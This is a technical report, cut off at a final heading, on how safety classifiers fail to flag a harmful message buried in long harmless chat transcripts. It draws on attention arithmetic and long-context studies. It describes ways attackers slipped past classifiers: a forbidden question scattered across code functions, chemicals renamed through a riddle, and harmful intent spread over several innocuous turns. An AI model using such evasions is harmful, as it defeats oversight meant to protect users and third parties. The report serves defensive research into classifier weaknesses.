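# Dilution of harmful signals when safety classifiers read long conversation transcripts

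## How a safety classifier reads a conversation, and what dilution means

A safety classifier is a model that reads text sent to or written by a chatbot and labels it safe or unsafe. Chatbot companies use these classifiers to block dangerous requests or to cut off an answer while the chatbot is still writing it. Many are guard models, which are language models trained for this job. Dilution is one way safety classifiers can fail. When only a small part of a long conversation is harmful, that part may have too little influence on the label, and the classifier labels the conversation safe when it would have labeled it unsafe if the harmless text around that part had been shorter.

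The conversations can be very long. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed a limit of one million tokens for all four current models. Anthropic elsewhere puts 200,000 tokens at about 500 pages, so a million is roughly 2,500 pages. Ordinary chats are much shorter, but one harmful message can now be surrounded by several books' worth of harmless text.

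### What goes in and what comes out

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen team, describes a fairly typical guard model. The model receives instructions, a safety policy, a list of categories (violence, self-harm, personal data and so on), the dialogue so far, and a format for the answer. It assigns a category and one of three labels, "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". The "controversial" label is for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. The model classifies only the user's latest query or the chatbot's latest response, using the earlier dialogue as context.

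Other developers classify the whole transcript, meaning all user and assistant turns so far, in order. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that sends the policy text and the transcript to a language model in a single call. The model returns a 0 or 1 for harmful intent, a 0 or 1 for harmful content, a confidence from 1 to 5 and a short justification. The conversation counts as harmful if either the intent or the content score is 1.

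Safety classifiers often base their labels on a numerical score. The classifier in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a conversation is a jailbreak, an attempt to get a chatbot past its safeguards. It flags the conversation when the probability reaches a threshold. In a live chat, it can make a new estimate after every turn from the whole conversation so far, but rereading the same history each time takes more computation.

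Safety classifiers read the whole conversation mainly because a message can look innocent without what came before it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on an earlier Anthropic system that checked the user's input and the chatbot's output separately. One attacker scattered the words of a forbidden question over several small functions in a piece of code and told the chatbot to put them together. Another used a riddle to rename chemicals, so that the answer was about "winter's breath" and made sense only alongside the riddle. The team then built a classifier that reads each output together with the conversation that led to it. Hired attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate per query. Two is a small number for estimating a rate, and the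 two systems guarded different chatbots, but the difference is in the expected direction. The new classifier cost about 50% more to run.

A chatbot can also become less likely to refuse in long chats, for instance when an attacker fills the prompt with examples of a chatbot complying. In this report, dilution refers instead to a fault in the classifier, the separate model that is supposed to catch the harm whether or not the chatbot refuses.

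### The basic terms, with one conversation

Suppose a user is chatting with a chatbot about gardening. In one message of 100 tokens, he asks how to poison his neighbour's dog without anyone finding out. The chatbot declines, and the conversation returns to roses. The full transcript has ten turns and 2,000 tokens.

The message about the dog is the harmful passage, which papers often call the needle. The rest is filler, or the haystack. The harmful share is the length of the harmful passage divided by the length of the whole input, here 100 / 2,000, or 5%. If the user keeps talking about roses until the transcript reaches 32,000 tokens, the harmful share falls to 0.3%, although the harmful passage hasn't changed.

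Suppose we test a classifier on 100 conversations that contain a message of this kind and 100 that do not. If it flags 80 of the unsafe ones, its unsafe recall is 80% and its false-negative rate is 20%. If it also flags 3 of the harmless ones, its false-positive rate is 3%. That rate would be far too high for a public chatbot, because nearly all traffic is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues say that refusing 0.38% of production traffic limited the earlier system's usefulness, and they reduced the figure to 0.05%. Lowering the threshold raises both unsafe recall and the false-positive rate, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

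Some classifiers score each turn or token separately and then combine the scores by a rule called pooling. Say the dog message scores 0.95 and each of the other nine turns scores 0.02. The maximum is 0.95, and the mean is 0.113, just above a threshold of 0.1. With 99 harmless turns instead of nine, the maximum is still 0.95, but the mean drops to 0.029, so a classifier that uses the mean misses the message. This is dilution by plain averaging, and it happens even if the classifier scores every turn correctly.

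Taking the maximum has its own weakness, because every extra turn adds another chance of a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless turn in a thousand, and its errors are independent across turns, it will flag about 1% of harmless ten-turn conversations and about 9.5% of harmless hundred-turn conversations. Developers use both kinds of rule. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) compares two strategies. One feeds in the whole conversation as a single input, cut off at the classifier's limit of 512 tokens. The other scores each turn and flags the conversation if any turn looks malicious, which is equivalent to taking the maximum. Cunningham and colleagues average token scores over a short sliding window while training their detector, so that one token with an abnormal score doesn't cause a whole exchange to be flagged.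 Hu and colleagues' detector learns how much weight to give each turn.

Dilution, strictly defined, is the loss of detection caused by a falling harmful share, as distinct from any loss caused by length itself. A classifier may fail at 32,000 tokens because its training never included inputs that long, in which case it would also fail on a text of that length that is harmful throughout. In ordinary chats, filler both lowers the harmful share and adds length, so researchers need an experiment that separates the two effects before they can attribute a failure to dilution.

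### Three situations that need separate evidence

The dog message is the easiest case. The turns around it are benign, and anyone who read it alone would call it unsafe. If a classifier flags it alone but misses it in the transcript, the surrounding text must somehow have caused the miss.

A subtly harmful turn is harder to classify. Suppose the user had asked which garden products are dangerous to dogs, how much a 30-kilo animal would have to eat, and whether it would notice the taste. All the evidence is still in one turn, but a worried dog owner could have written most of it, and a classifier might well be unsure even without any filler. If the classifier misses this turn in a long transcript, the miss may have little to do with dilution. A fair test of dilution compares the classifier's recall on the turn within a long transcript with its recall on the same turn alone.

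Some harm shows only when several turns are read together. A user might ask about slug pellets one day, what the neighbour's dog likes to eat on another, and later when the neighbours go on holiday. Each question is harmless alone, but together they could suggest a plan to poison the dog. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a defence for such conversations, argues that classifiers that look at each user message in isolation cannot detect escalation from turn to turn. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) place the moment of harm at the first turn where the chatbot's next answer would make the accumulated conversation sufficient for a harmful act. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) describes the same problem in image stories made over several requests, where the individual prompts and images can pass as harmless while the whole story is hateful. It proposes that the provider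 keep the user's inputs in order and judge their combined meaning before carrying out each new request.

When harm comes from a combination of turns, the harmful share is not well defined. The slug pellets, for example, count as part of the harmful passage only in hindsight. Taking the maximum over turns does not help, because no single turn scores high. A method that prevents the dilution of openly harmful turns may therefore do nothing here, or may make matters worse by cutting the connections between turns.

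A conversation can belong to different situations depending on what the classifier has to judge. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a set of test dialogues about images, includes pairs that open differently but have similar follow-up questions. In the unsafe dialogue about a photograph of a cliff, the user first asks which part would be best for pushing someone off, then asks questions that would be ordinary by themselves. A classifier that labels the latest question must connect it with the opening, while one that labels the whole transcript only needs to find the openly harmful opening.

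### Why attention can dilute

Guard models are transformers, the standard architecture of language models, and a transformer moves information between tokens by a step called attention. For each token, the model computes a score for every token that it may draw on, which in most chatbots and guard models means the token itself and all earlier ones. It turns the scores into weights and takes the weighted average of what those tokens carry. If the scores are e₁, e₂, …, e_L, the weight of token i is

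exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(e_L)).

This rule, the softmax, divides each exponential by the sum of all of them, so the weights add up to one. The result is therefore an average, and its size does not grow with the length of the text. The division also means each added token takes some weight, however little, from the tokens already there.

Now suppose that a classifier forms its verdict at the last token of an input of L tokens, of which n are harmful. Give every filler token a score of 0 and every harmful token a score of a. (Only the difference counts, since adding a constant to all scores cancels out.) Each harmful token then contributes eᵃ to the sum and each filler token contributes 1, so the harmful passage receives

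n·eᵃ / (n·eᵃ + L − n)

of the attention. With a = 3, a harmful token weighs about 20 times as much as a filler token. For a passage of 100 tokens, like the dog message, the formula gives these values:

| Input length L | Harmful share | Attention on the passage, a = 3 | Attention on the passage, a = 5.8 | a needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 95% | 99.7% | 0 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 51% | 95% | 2.9 |
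| 32,000 | 0.3% | 6% | 51% | 5.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 3% | 9.2 |

If a is 0, harmful tokens score no higher than the rest, and the passage's share of the attention weight equals its share of the transcript's length. *LaPA²* (2025), a paper on controlling long generated texts, also assumes equal expected scores and defines attention dilution as the steady fall in the weight on a fixed-length passage as the whole sequence grows.

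In odds form, the formula gives the ratio of attention on the passage to attention on the filler as eᵃ × n / (L − n). Length matters only through the ratio of harmful to harmless tokens, so doubling both changes nothing. In this model, the damage comes entirely from the falling share of harmful tokens. The score advantage needed to offset it grows slowly, with the logarithm of the length, as the last column of the table shows.

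This describes a single attention head. A transformer has many heads, each computing its own scores, and the retrieval model discussed below has 28 layers with 16 heads each. Real scores also vary from token to token. Training could give a few heads a large enough value of *a* to prevent dilution, so dilution is not inevitable, and its extent in a given classifier has to be measured. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measures it inside several guard models.

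*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this. It proves that if attention scores stay within fixed bounds, the weight on any single token must shrink towards zero as the number of tokens grows, and it shows that scores do stay within bounds in a transformer with a finite vocabulary. The length at which this becomes a problem depends on the spread between a head's highest and lowest scores. In two of Google's Gemma models, reading about 4,000 tokens of code, the spread averaged 5.7 and 5.8. At 32,000 tokens, a head with a spread of 5.8 could just about keep half its attention on the dog message, but only if every harmful token had its top score and every filler token its bottom one, which is unlikely.

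But averages hide the heads with the widest score spreads, which can best resist dilution. The widest spread in the smaller Gemma model was 14.8, which in principle lets one token hold half of a head's attention against about 2.6 million others. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) derives a similar limit for a wider family of attention rules and notes that the bound is informative only at lengths far beyond the exponential of the score range. For a head with a spread of 14.8, no chat that fits into a current model is long enough. However, the Gemma figures come from general-purpose models reading code, so they don't show whether a guard model's wide-spread heads respond to harm.

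A classifier may still flag a harmful passage that receives only a small share of its attention. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023), a study of how transformers make errors when recalling a stored value, points out that dilution by length does not necessarily affect a layer's output. Transformers rescale their intermediate results, so a weak signal can regain its strength if few other signals compete with it. In the study's task, length alone does not harm the final prediction as long as the number of competing instructions stays limited. By analogy, filler that resembles harmful text should interfere with a classifier more than filler on an unrelated topic.

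A related task shows how these effects combine in a trained model. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to find the one document in its input that answers a question. As the collection grew to 10,000 documents (about a million tokens), far more than in training, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. At that size, the model named the right document 0.2% of the time on one dataset. Individual attention heads still gave that document their highest score more often than the model named it, so some of the information was present but was lost in the averaging.

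Two changes brought the figure back up to 20.0%. One restricted attention to fewer documents in the middle layers, and the other multiplied the scores by the logarithm of the number of documents. The arithmetic above shows why a logarithm works. Multiplying all scores by ln L turns the advantage a into a·ln L, so each harmful token weighs Lᵃ instead of eᵃ. If a is at least 1, the passage's total weight then grows at least as fast as the filler's. A conventional search model with the same base reached 20.2%, which suggests that most of the remaining shortfall came from the difficulty of the task. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that one scaling factor for the whole model is too crude, since different heads need different amounts of sharpening.

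## What general long-context tests show about position and length

The worry that a classifier will overlook harm in a long transcript comes largely from research on a different task, answering questions about facts in long texts. Researchers hide a fact in a long text, ask a language model a question about it, and check the answer. They choose the text's length and the fact's position, so they can measure the effect of each.

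### The U-shaped curve

The best-known result comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia, exactly one of which contained the answer. The 2,655 questions were real Google queries. A search program picked the other passages for their relevance to the question, so they were tempting as well as useless. Twenty passages came to about 3,000 tokens and thirty to about 4,400. The team then moved the answer passage from place to place. With 20 passages, the models answered this percentage of questions correctly:

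| Model | No passages | Answer passage alone | Answer 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 88.3 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 76.1 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 81.9 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 83.4 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo was most accurate when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of the input, and least accurate when it was near the middle. At its least accurate, the model did slightly worse than when it had no passages and answered from memory.

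For two of these models, length hurt performance more than position did. MPT-30B-Instruct scored 25.6 points lower with the answer passage at the best of the five positions among 20 passages than with that passage alone. Moving it to the worst position lowered the score by another 4.5 points. For Claude-1.3, the drops were 16.0 and 4.2 points. Length and position also interact. When the number of passages rose from 10 to 30, a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a longer input limit lost 3.5 points if the answer came first and about ten if it was in the middle, but gained about one if it came last.

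The U-shaped position effect has since mostly disappeared in the strongest models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the 20-document test with questions from another collection. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 22 for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but the change is large. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, still had a gap of 6.8 points in English and 9.8 in Spanish. The team also describes models that write out long reasoning before answering as nearly immune to position bias. Many guard models are small and give their label immediately, so they are more like the weaker models in this test.

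The U-shaped curve does not appear in every test. *HELMET* (2024), a set of long-context tests, extended the experiment to 128,000 tokens and found that models were generally biased toward the most recent text, and often did better with a fact in the middle than at the start. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same bias in questions about long computer programs, particularly those in COBOL, an old business language. *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) detected no disadvantage for the middle in prompts of 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, where the proportion of relevant items mattered more than their position.

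*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) proposes that the U comes from the model's architecture. Each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, and each layer also passes its input straight through, so the first and last tokens have the most influence on the output even before training. Chowdhury measured a U in untrained versions of two architectures. Training can evidently flatten or tilt it, so the shape in any particular guard model is hard to predict.

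Position may matter less than the curve suggests for a classifier that checks a live chat after every turn, because the newest message is always near the end, where most of these models do well. A harmful message moves to the middle only later, so the risk is greater for classifiers that read finished transcripts, or when a new message is harmful only in light of an old one. Cutting out the middle of a long transcript because models use it badly would also be a mistake, since the classifier would then miss any harm there. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) calls this inference a non-sequitur, because models may still be using information that is hard to use.

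### When the question and the answer share few words

A question often shares words with the passage that answers it, and matching those words helps a model find the passage. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy et al., 2025) introduces a test that removes most of this help. In one item, the hidden sentence is that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To pick that sentence out of thousands, the model must know that the opera house is in Dresden and use that knowledge. A harder version replaces Dresden in the question with Saxony, the state that Dresden is in, which adds a second step.

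By 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models were at or below half of their short-prompt scores. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. With the length held at 32,000 tokens and only the question changed, accuracy was 98.5% when the question repeated the words of the hidden sentence, 56.2% when it needed one step of inference, and 25.9% when it needed two. So the model could search 32,000 tokens of text when it had words to search for. On the two-step questions, the total length mattered more than the sentence's position.

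Small models do much worse. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested two models about the size of many guard models. As the input grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score fell from 36.7% to 17.2%, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a more ordinary question-answering task over the same range, both fell only from around 86% to around 76%. The paper's remedy, which changes how the model encodes token positions, raised the NoLiMa scores at 32,000 tokens to 29.1% and 8.3%, respectively.

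Harm that is implied rather than stated resembles the harder NoLiMa questions. Suppose that, during the long chat about roses, the user mentions that the neighbour's Labrador will eat anything inside a sausage and asks which slug pellets have no smell, without mentioning poisoning. To connect this message with a policy category such as violence or animal cruelty, the classifier has to infer that slug pellets can kill a dog and that the user may want to kill this one. An open request to poison the dog requires much less inference. If the analogy holds, recall should fall faster with length for implied harm than for open harm, even where a classifier handles both well in short chats.

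### Whether length hurts by itself

In all of these tests, longer inputs also contain more distracting text. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the distraction but keep the length. They split ordinary problems into evidence and a question, such as the description of a school maths problem and the question about it, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two, first using essays. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite both parts word for word and counted any deviation as a failure. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam questions perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them had dropped by 24.2%.

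The team then replaced the essays with blank space. Both open models, Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, still lost at least 7% on every task. Moving the evidence directly before the question did not eliminate the losses. Finally, the team masked the filler so that the models could not attend to it, but kept the evidence as far from the question as before. With 30,000 masked tokens, the losses ranged from 7.9 points (Mistral, writing code) to 50 points (Llama, both on code and on adding up three numbers from a list). GPT-4o, which the team could test only with blank space, never lost more than 8.5 points.

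In the masked condition, the model gives no attention weight to the filler, so this loss cannot be dilution as defined here. If the same loss occurs in safety classifiers, some misses in long transcripts would not depend on how much of the transcript is harmful, and focusing attention more sharply on the harmful passage would not prevent them.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) raises a serious objection to attributing the result to length. Liu points out that masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers, which models never encounter in training. In the paper's test, a model has to retrieve a code from a hidden sentence giving "the secret code of the river". Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96 to 99% of the time with 32,000 tokens of visible but neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), but only about half the time with the same filler masked. Blank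 space also has an effect beyond added length. On exam questions, the same model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with about 4,000 tokens of blanks.

Competing answers did lower accuracy in this test. When the filler consisted of sentences in the same form as the hidden one, and some of them gave the river a different code, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Some shorter inputs happened to contain no conflicting code for the river, and in those, sentences about other codes barely reduced accuracy.

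Liu also measured attention in the eight heads that attended most to the hidden sentence when the prompt was short. Across five models of at most 3 billion parameters, the logarithm of the attention left on the sentence explained 35 to 58% of the variation in the loss, while length explained at most 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, performance barely changed until the sentence's share of attention dropped to about 0.35, and then it collapsed. This fits the earlier point that a model can tolerate some dilution, but the study did not manipulate attention directly, so it cannot show that reduced attention caused the failures.

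The objection is strong for simple look-up tasks, but it doesn't refute the original finding. Du and colleagues tested reasoning, and the losses they found with essays involved neither masking nor blanks. The look-up study has no results for exam questions with visible filler beyond about 4,000 tokens. Length alone may still hurt performance when a model has to reason, and recognizing a veiled threat is closer to reasoning than to copying a four-digit code.

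### What frontier models could do in 2026

The most relevant recent test is MRCR, because its input is a conversation. As *Distractor-Aware Truncation* explains, the user makes the same request several times over many rounds, and the model must reproduce one particular reply. With eight such requests, the other seven replies are near-perfect distractors. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100.0% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to a million. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and 73.8% on the same ranges.

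These are OpenAI's figures for its own models on its own benchmark. Each is the model's best score at any setting of reasoning effort, and none is broken down by position. But a model that makes so few errors at these lengths cannot be much less accurate in the middle of the context on this task. Sol's drop of almost 18 points between the two ranges shows that length was still reducing a frontier model's performance shortly before. The announcement has no long-context result for questions that share few words with the passage, where the NoLiMa losses were greatest. A company that runs a classifier on every message also has a strong reason to choose a model much smaller than Astra.

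### From finding a fact to noticing harm

The question in a retrieval test specifies what to find. A safety policy names broad categories, and the relevant passage might fall under any of them without using the policy's wording. For this reason alone, a classifier's task looks more like NoLiMa than the river code.

Training may offset much of this difficulty. The models tested in NoLiMa read about the opera house before they saw the question about Dresden, whereas a guard model gets essentially the same question every time. It can learn to flag a request for poison as harmful while reading it, and then only has to find that flag at the end. The policy also usually comes before the conversation in the prompt, so the model can interpret each turn in light of it. Liu and colleagues tried something similar by putting the question both before and after the data. One model's worst-case accuracy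 at looking up a random string of characters rose from 45.6% to 100%, but the change made little difference on the Wikipedia questions. Putting the policy first is therefore probably not enough to help a classifier detect harm that takes some interpretation.

A second difference is that most conversations contain nothing harmful, whereas retrieval tests normally guarantee that the answer is there. In a retrieval test, the model only has to rank the answer above the alternatives, but a classifier has to decide whether the most suspicious thing in the transcript is harmful enough to flag. Suppose a classifier gives the dog message a score of 0.95 and the most suspicious harmless message 0.30 when it reads each one alone. If a long transcript lowers these scores to 0.60 and 0.20, the dog message still ranks first by a wide margin, so a retrieval test would show no loss, but a classifier with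 a threshold of 0.9 would miss it.

Developers can't simply lower the threshold. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags about 110 harmless conversations for every harmful one it catches. Retrieval accuracy may therefore overstate how safe a classifier is. It may also understate it, because a classifier only has to detect that one reply is harmful, not tell eight similar replies apart or quote any of them.

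Filler also plays a different role in safety classification than in retrieval tests. Random numbers in a retrieval test aren't evidence for a wrong answer, but twenty pages about roses are, in a sense, evidence that a conversation is safe. Only tests on guard models can show whether these models treat such pages as neutral text or as evidence against a harmful label.

*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) uses a retrieval test that is closer to classification. It inserts a medical fact into French clinical documents of up to 8,192 tokens and has the model answer yes or no to whether a given fact is present. Half the examples are negative, with a different drug or dose in the same kind of sentence, so the test can measure false alarms. But the model is still given the exact fact to check, and half the examples are positive, whereas very few real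 chatbot conversations are harmful.

The retrieval results support some predictions about when classifiers will miss harmful content. Small classifiers should have more trouble than large ones, length should make veiled harm harder to detect more than it does open harm, and harmless talk about poisons should interfere with detection more than talk about roses. The results can't be used to estimate how much recall a particular classifier loses at 32,000 tokens, or how many harmless conversations of that length it would flag.

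## Finding harmful sentences in long lists of harmless ones

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *On the Sensitivity of Instruction-tuned LLMs to Harmful Sentences in Long Inputs*, ran a test similar to a retrieval test, but for harmful content. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences into a numbered list and asked a language model for the numbers of the harmful ones. The model has to apply a definition of harm to every sentence, without being told how many are harmful.

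### The set-up

The sentences come from three public datasets, one each for hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. The hate speech prompt defines hate speech as abuse that targets a group, or a person for belonging to one. Plain insults do not count, so in the prompt's examples "You are stupid" is not hate speech, but "Muslims don't belong here" is. The model should leave out any sentence it is unsure about.

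The lists in the main runs were 600 to 6,000 tokens long. Usually 5% to 50% of the sentences were harmful, though the share went as low as 1%. The researchers repeated each setting 128 times. The models were LLaMA-3, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral, all general-purpose models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen-2.5 and Mistral accept longer inputs, so the researchers also tested them on lists of 15,000 and 30,000 tokens. To compare positions and types of harm, they kept the list at 1,500 tokens and the harmful share at 25%.

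As a baseline, each model also judged every sentence alone, answering yes or no. Recall here counts sentences rather than conversations, and precision is the fraction of flagged sentences that are harmful. The baseline gave these percentages:

| Dataset | Model | Recall, explicit harm | Recall, implicit harm | Precision, all harm | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | LLaMA-3 | 95.9 | 87.7 | 60.6 | 60 |
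| Hate speech | Qwen-2.5 | 88.5 | 68.6 | 71.9 | 31 |
| Hate speech | Mistral | 97.7 | 88.6 | 61.6 | 58 |
| Offensive language | LLaMA-3 | 94.0 | 80.6 | 60.0 | 58 |
| Offensive language | Qwen-2.5 | 86.6 | 59.1 | 69.7 | 32 |
| Offensive language | Mistral | 90.5 | 72.4 | 63.8 | 47 |
| Toxic comments | LLaMA-3 | 99.5 | 96.6 | 76.4 | 30 |
| Toxic comments | Qwen-2.5 | 98.2 | 87.9 | 87.8 | 13 |
| Toxic comments | Mistral | 98.8 | 95.1 | 76.5 | 30 |

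The last column is calculated from the paper's other figures. Those figures also imply that half of the baseline sentences were harmful, which makes precision higher than it would be if harmful sentences were rarer. LLaMA-3's precision on toxic comments is 76%, but in a set of 200 comments of which 10 are toxic, the same error rates would produce about 10 correct flags and 58 false ones, a precision of 15%.

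Older models also tended to flag harmless sentences. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Go To Extremes*, tested three models on the same hate speech data and two other datasets. On the hate speech data, Mixtral-8x7b's recall exceeded its precision by 20 to 50 points, depending on the prompt. The team attributes the false alarms to harmless sentences that mention sensitive groups or topics, such as a news headline about vandals targeting the home of black women. GPT-3.5-Turbo's precision and recall were more balanced.

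### What happens in a long list

Recall fell as the lists grew longer and as the share of harmful sentences shrank. Qwen-2.5 and Mistral showed the same patterns at 15,000 and 30,000 tokens. In a separate run, Ghorbanpour and Fraser fixed the number of harmful sentences at values between 10 and 100, then added harmless ones for a total of up to 200 sentences. LLaMA-3's recall and precision both dropped. The other two models also lost recall, though their performance stayed fairly steady when the list had at least 50 harmful sentences.

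Adding harmless sentences also makes the list longer, so this run is not the clean test of dilution that the paper presents it as. The main runs better separate the effects of dilution and length. In those runs, recall fell when the harmful share fell and the length stayed the same, as dilution predicts. But recall also fell as lists got longer with the share held constant, which dilution can't explain.

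Some of the length effect may come from the answer format. At 30 tokens a sentence, a list of 30,000 tokens has 1,000 sentences, and if a quarter of them are harmful, the correct answer lists 250 sentence numbers. A model that stops writing too early loses recall even if it detected every harmful sentence. A classifier that only needs to output "unsafe" doesn't have this problem.

The models generally found harmful sentences most reliably in the first third of the list and least reliably in the last, though Mistral did slightly better in the middle than at the beginning on two datasets. This pattern matches neither the U-shaped curve nor the bias toward recent text in *HELMET*. If it held for safety classifiers, they would be most likely to miss harm in the newest messages of a live chat, which come last. But the format could also explain the pattern, because the models had to write the numbers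 in ascending order and any answer that ended too early would leave out the sentences at the end. The test also covered only 1,500 tokens.

The effect of the harmful share on recall needs to be corrected for lucky guesses. In the long lists, models flagged close to the true number of harmful sentences, even when they flagged the wrong ones. A model that flagged the right number at random would have a recall of 50% on a list that is half harmful and 5% on a list that is 5% harmful. So recall should fall somewhat as harm becomes rarer, because guesses are less likely to be right.

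### Why the long list sometimes did better

When only a small share of the sentences was harmful, the models sometimes scored a higher macro-F1 on the long list than on single sentences. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for harmful sentences and the F1 for harmless ones, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The models flagged far fewer harmless sentences in the list.

In the earlier example of 200 comments, 10 of them toxic, LLaMA-3's baseline error rates give a macro-F1 of about 54%. If it flagged only 10 comments when given all 200 in one list, and 5 of those were toxic (hypothetical counts), macro-F1 would rise to 74%, although recall would drop from 98% to 50%. This may be a good trade for a website whose moderators have to read every flagged comment, but it is a poor one for a classifier that is supposed to catch the message about poisoning a dog.

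It isn't clear whether the long list made harmful sentences harder to recognize or just made the models less likely to flag any sentence, as a higher threshold would. In the second case, lowering the threshold would recover the lost recall. Telling the two apart would require a score for each sentence, so that recall could be compared at the same false-positive rate, but the models returned only sentence numbers.

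Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that the models have an expectation of how common harmful content is. If so, the models would treat harmless sentences as some evidence that neighbouring sentences are harmless too. Half of the example sentences in the hate speech prompt were hateful, whatever the proportion in the list, so the models were not simply copying the example's proportion.

But the list and the single sentences also came with different instructions, and the wording of a prompt matters a good deal when abuse is implied. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, reports that the same model can classify such a sentence as harmful under one prompt template and neutral under another. The difference in prompts, rather than the presence of other sentences, may therefore explain some of the reduction in false alarms.

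### When the surrounding text is relevant

The sentences in these lists are unrelated, whereas the turns of a conversation often explain one another. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) reports that ToxiShield, a detector built for discussions among programmers, often flagged a single frustrated remark without taking the rest of the thread into account. The study also had a language model label whole conversations. Annotators checked the labels and found that 7 of 200 conversations labeled toxic were non-toxic, and 4 of 4,800 labeled non-toxic were toxic.

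These results fit the idea that context prevents false alarms, but they don't establish it. ToxiShield is built on BERT, an older type of language model, so the two detectors differ in more than the amount of text they read. The 4 in 4,800 is also a fraction of the conversations labeled non-toxic, whereas a false-negative rate is usually the fraction of toxic conversations that a detector misses. If toxic conversations are rare, missing one in every 1,200 conversations labeled non-toxic could still mean missing a substantial fraction of the toxic ones.

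In another test, relevant context helped mainly with recall. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) used 4,500 YouTube and TikTok comments in Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian, and gave the models a short description of the context. With the description, GPT-3.5 Turbo missed 331 fewer toxic comments. GPT-4.1 reached the highest precision, 94%, without context. When a comment was about something the description did not mention, such as a foul in a sports match, the description sometimes led to false alarms.

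Earlier results on hate speech are just as mixed. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) cites gains of 2 to 6 points in F1 from adding article titles, usernames or previous comments, but also cites studies in which generic context made no difference or lowered performance. A classifier probably benefits from a turn that changes the meaning of a suspicious message, but not from thirty more turns about roses, which may make it less likely to flag anything.

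### Explicit and implicit harm

In the baseline, with no surrounding text, recall was 3 to 27 points lower for implicit harm than for explicit harm. A classifier that misses a veiled threat in a long transcript might therefore have missed it even in isolation. The gap was widest for Qwen-2.5, which also flagged the fewest harmless sentences on every dataset. LLaMA-3 caught 88% of the implicit hate speech, but it also flagged 60% of the harmless sentences, so its high recall is weak evidence that it understood the implications.

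Explicit harm was also easier to find than implied harm in the lists of 1,500 tokens. Since that comparison used only one length, it can't test the prediction that length hurts detection of implied harm more than detection of explicit harm.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested 520 harmful requests, varying both the amount of filler and whether the request was explicit. When a request appeared word for word in the input, the models responded safely 100% of the time with no filler, 96% with 16,000 tokens of it and 95% with 64,000. When they had to infer the request from fragments, the rate was only 52 to 60% without filler, depending on the kind of inference, and filler widened the gap. This supports the prediction only indirectly, because the study measures whether a chatbot avoids carrying out a harmful request, and a chatbot may recognize harm and still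 comply. A request split into fragments also differs from a single sentence with a veiled meaning.

### From a list of numbers to one verdict

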